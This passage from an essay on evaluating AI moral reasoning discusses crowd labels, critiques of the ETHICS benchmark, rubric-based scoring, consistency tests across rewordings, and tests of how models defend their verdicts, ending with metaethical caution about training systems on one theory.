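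LaCroix and Luccioni propose measuring how well a system conforms to a stated set of values. They think values are plainly relative, so anyone who uses such a test has to say whose values they are. A hospital could publish its values and test an AI system against them, and it would be clear that a good score didn't prove the system was ethical.

This is the relativist's way of checking Jane's claim against the standards of her town, and it has the same strengths. The evaluator can ask the people who stated the values whether the system has applied them correctly. But "values are relative" can mean either that Jane and Eric hold different values, which nobody denies, or that what *is* valuable differs between them, which realists and relativists dispute. The proposal leaves that dispute open.

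Stated values also need interpreting. Jane and Eric would both sign a statement that said "avoid causing unnecessary suffering" but would label the question about bacon differently. If a committee wrote the statement, its members might disagree in the same way. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that somebody still has to do the difficult work of deciding which values are appropriate.

### Labels from a crowd

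Most evaluators still use answer keys. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. In 52 of them, the researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference, often the opinions of crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online.

An evaluator can defend crowd labels in two ways. She can say that the crowd's standards are the ground truth, which is a form of relativism. Or she can say that independent moral facts exist and that the crowd is usually right about them. This is a form of realism, and Street and Joyce would want her to justify the assumption that the crowd is reliable.

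In either case she has to turn many opinions into one label. Snoswell and colleagues point out that different ways of combining opinions give different results, and that the combined opinions may be inconsistent even if each person's own opinions are consistent. Suppose Jane, Eric and a third labeller, Ruth, answer three questions, and the evaluator goes by the majority.

| Labeller | Does the farm do wrong? | If it does, is it wrong to buy its bacon? | Is it wrong to buy its bacon? |
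|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eric | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each of the three is consistent. Ruth thinks the farm does wrong but its customers don't. But the majority's answers contradict one another, so a system that reasoned correctly from the first two labels would be marked wrong on the third.

Labels can also be careless. ETHICS is a widely cited benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built with the help of crowdworkers. It has separate sets of questions for different moral theories. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, who both trained as philosophers, took 100 random questions from each of three sets and labelled them again. They found several kinds of fault:

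- In the set on utilitarianism, which asks which of two situations is more pleasant, their labels differed from the crowd's on 19% of the pairs.
- In the same set, 17% of the questions needed more context before anyone could answer them. So did 8% of the questions in the set on deontology.
- A further 18% of the deontology questions didn't test ethics at all, because a person could answer them just by knowing what is physically impossible.

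The 19% disagreement doesn't show that the crowd was wrong each time, since a degree in philosophy doesn't make someone an authority on what is pleasant. But a system that agreed perfectly with the two philosophers would score only about 81% on that set, so an evaluator who saw one system score 81% and another 90% couldn't conclude that the second was better. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object that utilitarians can care about things other than pleasure, and that following a rule doesn't make someone a deontologist, since some utilitarians follow rules too. The mistakes they point out are about the content of moral theories, so the evaluators could have corrected them without knowing which theory is true.

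Snoswell and colleagues think moral ground truth is out of reach except in extreme cases. They want evaluators to ask, as Rawls might, whether a system is reasonable. A reasonable system reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Much of this can be tested without a list of correct answers, but somebody has to set the acceptable range. People in a slave-owning society would probably have included the defence of slavery in it.

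### Scoring the considerations and not the verdict

People who reach different verdicts on a moral question often agree about which considerations are relevant. Jane and Eric could both say that a good answer to the question about bacon should mention the pigs' suffering, the customer's pleasure and how little difference one customer makes. An evaluator could give an answer marks for mentioning each of these without grading its verdict.

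*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested five skills: noticing the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying why they matter, reaching an overall conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. The researchers collected answers from six language models and from members of the public, then asked nearly 600 other members of the public to compare the answers in pairs. On twelve cases from earlier research, none of the models did significantly worse than people on any skill, and most did better on some.

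For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote twelve new cases and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than people at noticing those features. For the weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimate implies that an assessor would prefer the human answer about 59% of the time. Earlier benchmarks may therefore have overstated the models' ability by picking out the relevant features for them. All six models are old, so the result is more useful as evidence about tests than about current systems.

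The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers, and the assessors rated them no higher than the public's. Perhaps philosophers are no better at these skills, or perhaps the assessors couldn't recognise better answers, which is the credentials problem again. On average, about 73% of the assessors who saw the same pair of answers chose the more popular one. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because if eight people chose by tossing coins, the more popular answer would still get about 64% of the votes on average.

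Experts can instead write rubrics for grading answers. For MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, philosophers wrote rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each rubric lists between ten and thirty points that a good analysis should cover, with a weight for each. An AI judge then checks which points a model's answer covers. Strong models covered roughly 60 to 75% of the weighted points, and MoReBench concluded that models' moral reasoning was still limited.

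Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, replied that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists of considerations while the models had written essays, and a good essay doesn't mention everything. When they asked three leading models to write rubrics for 100 of the cases, the models' rubrics captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the human ones. The models' essays on the same cases scored 68% to 72%.

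This is good evidence that the models can list the same considerations as philosophers, but weaker evidence that they reason well, because four much smaller models captured between 81% and 86%. The smaller models' essays had scored below 60%, so the essays separated strong models from weak ones much better than the lists did. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a rubric shows what a model knows, and that organising this knowledge into a sound analysis is a different ability.

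Considerations found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered those found only in the human rubrics by 2.26 to 1. Nearly half of the model-only considerations concerned framing and practical wisdom, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Without that category, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. The two sets of rubrics were almost level on consequences, harms and benefits.

Zhu and Lazar used AI models to check the human rubrics against MoReBench's own rule that each point should be one that most good answers would include. They rewrote the 44% that broke the rule, and the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. In verifier terms, the original rubrics were incomplete because they rejected good answers that took a different approach. Loosening a rubric can make it unsound, meaning that it accepts bad answers. There is some sign of this, since one of the smallest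 models scored 89.0 on the new version.

A rubric doesn't depend on a particular metaethics, so realists, constructivists and expressivists could all use one. But using one assumes that people who disagree about the verdict agree about what is relevant. If Eric thinks that a pig's suffering isn't a moral consideration, a rubric that gives marks for mentioning it favors Jane's view.

### Testing consistency without a key

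Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine language models much as Schwitzgebel and Cushman had tested philosophers, by changing something that shouldn't matter. They put each model in charge of a simulated task that ended in a choice between two defensible actions. In one scenario, a model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but there are signs that only immediate action will prevent a spill.

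Libert and colleagues wrote each scenario in five different wordings and at five levels of seriousness. The worst leak would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model and looked for four things:

- **Stability.** Rewording the scenario shouldn't change how often the model chooses an action.
- **Monotonicity.** As the stakes rise, the model may change its choice, but it shouldn't swing back and forth.
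- **Decisiveness.** The model should usually make the same choice in the same situation. If it chooses an action with probability p at every level of seriousness, its score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 1 if it always does the same thing, 0.64 if it does so 90% of the time, and 0 if it is as unpredictable as a coin.
- **Pareto viability.** In extra versions of each scenario, everyone affected prefers one option and those in charge permit it. The model should choose that option.

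Libert and colleagues describe only the last of these as a moral commitment, and it is a very mild one. Opposite policies can do about equally well on the test. In a scenario about a bank's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always told the customer the details, while Kimi K2.6 usually followed its instruction to send the customer a link. Their overall scores for that scenario were 0.81 and 0.80.

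No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. If the scenario with the 99-point shift has a right answer, the model was wrong about half the time, averaged over the two wordings, whichever answer is right.

From this, Libert and colleagues suggest that agents built on language models can't yet be meaningfully aligned with a set of values. Three scenarios are too few to support so broad a claim. The scenarios were also designed to be close calls, and a system that wavers on those may be steady on clear ones. If two options are equally good, tossing a coin is coherent, although that policy scores zero on the test. A choice that depends on wording is hard to defend, though, so the finding about stability is the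 most serious.

Checking for consistency requires weaker metaethical assumptions than any other substitute for ground truth. Realists, relativists and expressivists all have reason to reject a verdict that changes with the wording. But an evaluator has to know which changes are irrelevant, and that can itself be a moral question. Suppose she replaces the pigs in a scenario with dogs. Jane would say the verdict should stay the same and Eric would say it may change, so the evaluator can't mark the result without taking sides.

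### Testing whether a justification survives questions

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026), by the same three researchers, also tests how well models defend their verdicts. A model first gives a verdict on a dilemma and its reasons. A second model, acting as judge, identifies the type of argument and asks questions suited to that type. If Eric were taking the test and said that buying bacon is fine because one customer makes no difference, the judge might ask how he knows this and whether it would be true if many people reasoned as he does. Two judges then score whether his claims are reasonable, relevant and sufficient to support his conclusion.

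Nine models defended their verdicts on 200 dilemmas. The two judges found at least one failure in 18% of the defences, but the models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only about 2%. In most failures, a model weakened its claim under questioning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 55% of its defences and GPT-5.4 on 1%. These two models were also the judges, which is a reason for caution, though both judges rated Claude Sonnet 4.6 poorly.

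Weakening a claim isn't clearly a fault, since a person who hears a good objection ought to concede something. Henselmans and colleagues say that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one, so an evaluator who relied on it might reward stubbornness.

The test assumes standards of good argument but no particular moral theory. It is closest in spirit to Scanlon's idea that we owe one another justifications, but a realist can use it too. It can expose a verdict that rests on a contradiction or a false claim. It wouldn't distinguish between Jane and Eric, because both have been answering objections for years. The nine models that mostly defended their verdicts well are the same nine that did poorly on consistency, so a model may defend whatever verdict the wording has led it to.

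Julia Haas and colleagues set out a research programme in *Nature* in 2026. As Henselmans and colleagues explain it, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. They want tests designed to make an imitation fail, because a model might reproduce the results of moral reasoning by some different process, which they call the "facsimile problem". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another difficulty they raise, which is that many considerations interact in a moral judgment, some of them not moral and some irrelevant.

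Henselmans and colleagues think their results count against the strongest form of the facsimile worry, that a model's argument would collapse as soon as someone challenged its steps. That seems right, but a good enough imitation could also answer common objections. Throughout the programme, evaluators need to know which considerations are relevant, but they don't need to know the correct verdict. People broadly agree on the relevant considerations in most everyday cases, but much less in the case of the pigs.

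### Building a system on a contested metaethics

Evaluations matter partly because developers can use them to train models. Snoswell and colleagues hope that a good verifier of moral reasoning could help train better reasoners. Like Millidge, they rely on the gap between judging and producing. Libert and colleagues warn against training on their own scores, since the easiest way for a model to raise them might be to follow rules rigidly. Training on an evaluation could build the evaluator's assumptions about morality into a system's behavior.

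Wei Dai, who doubted that moral arguments could be checked like proofs, warned in 2025 against building AI systems on a metaethical theory of one's own. He compared this with cryptography, where beginners learn not to rely on codes they have invented themselves, because people are bad at seeing the flaws in their own ideas. An expert can often prove that a code is weak by breaking it. Philosophers can rarely refute a theory so decisively, because its defender can accept its awkward consequences, as Eric can with the crated dog. Dai advised against being so confident in a theory that a highly consequential system depends on it, but he didn't want people to stop proposing theories.

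Dai recognised a weakness in the comparison. A programmer who doesn't trust her own code can use a standard one that experts have tried and failed to break for years, but there is no standard metaethics. Developers also can't avoid choosing, because training on crowd labels or a philosopher's rubric already favours some views over others. And people manage to be kind and honest without a metaethical theory, so perhaps an AI system doesn't need one either. A more modest version of Dai's advice survives these objections. In that version, developers should prefer methods that would still be acceptable if their favourite theory turned out to be false, and should leave room to correct them.

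Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values that the company wants its Claude models to have. It uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, whatever their metaethical status turns out to be. Anthropic doesn't try to settle whether ethics is objective, depends on attitudes or culture, is indeterminate, or rests on a confusion. It says that people can sincerely try to be good without settling this first, and that Claude can too. It also asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility suitable for open empirical ones, and to treat moral intuitions as evidence.

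This avoids the mistake Dai warned about, because no single theory has to be true for the constitution to make sense. But it is hard to combine with LaCroix and Luccioni's proposal to test systems against stated values. An evaluator can check whether Claude follows the constitution's more specific rules, such as those on honesty. To check whether Claude is good in the sense the constitution intends, she needs to know what the correct metaethics implies about cases like Eric's bacon, which Anthropic has deliberately left open.
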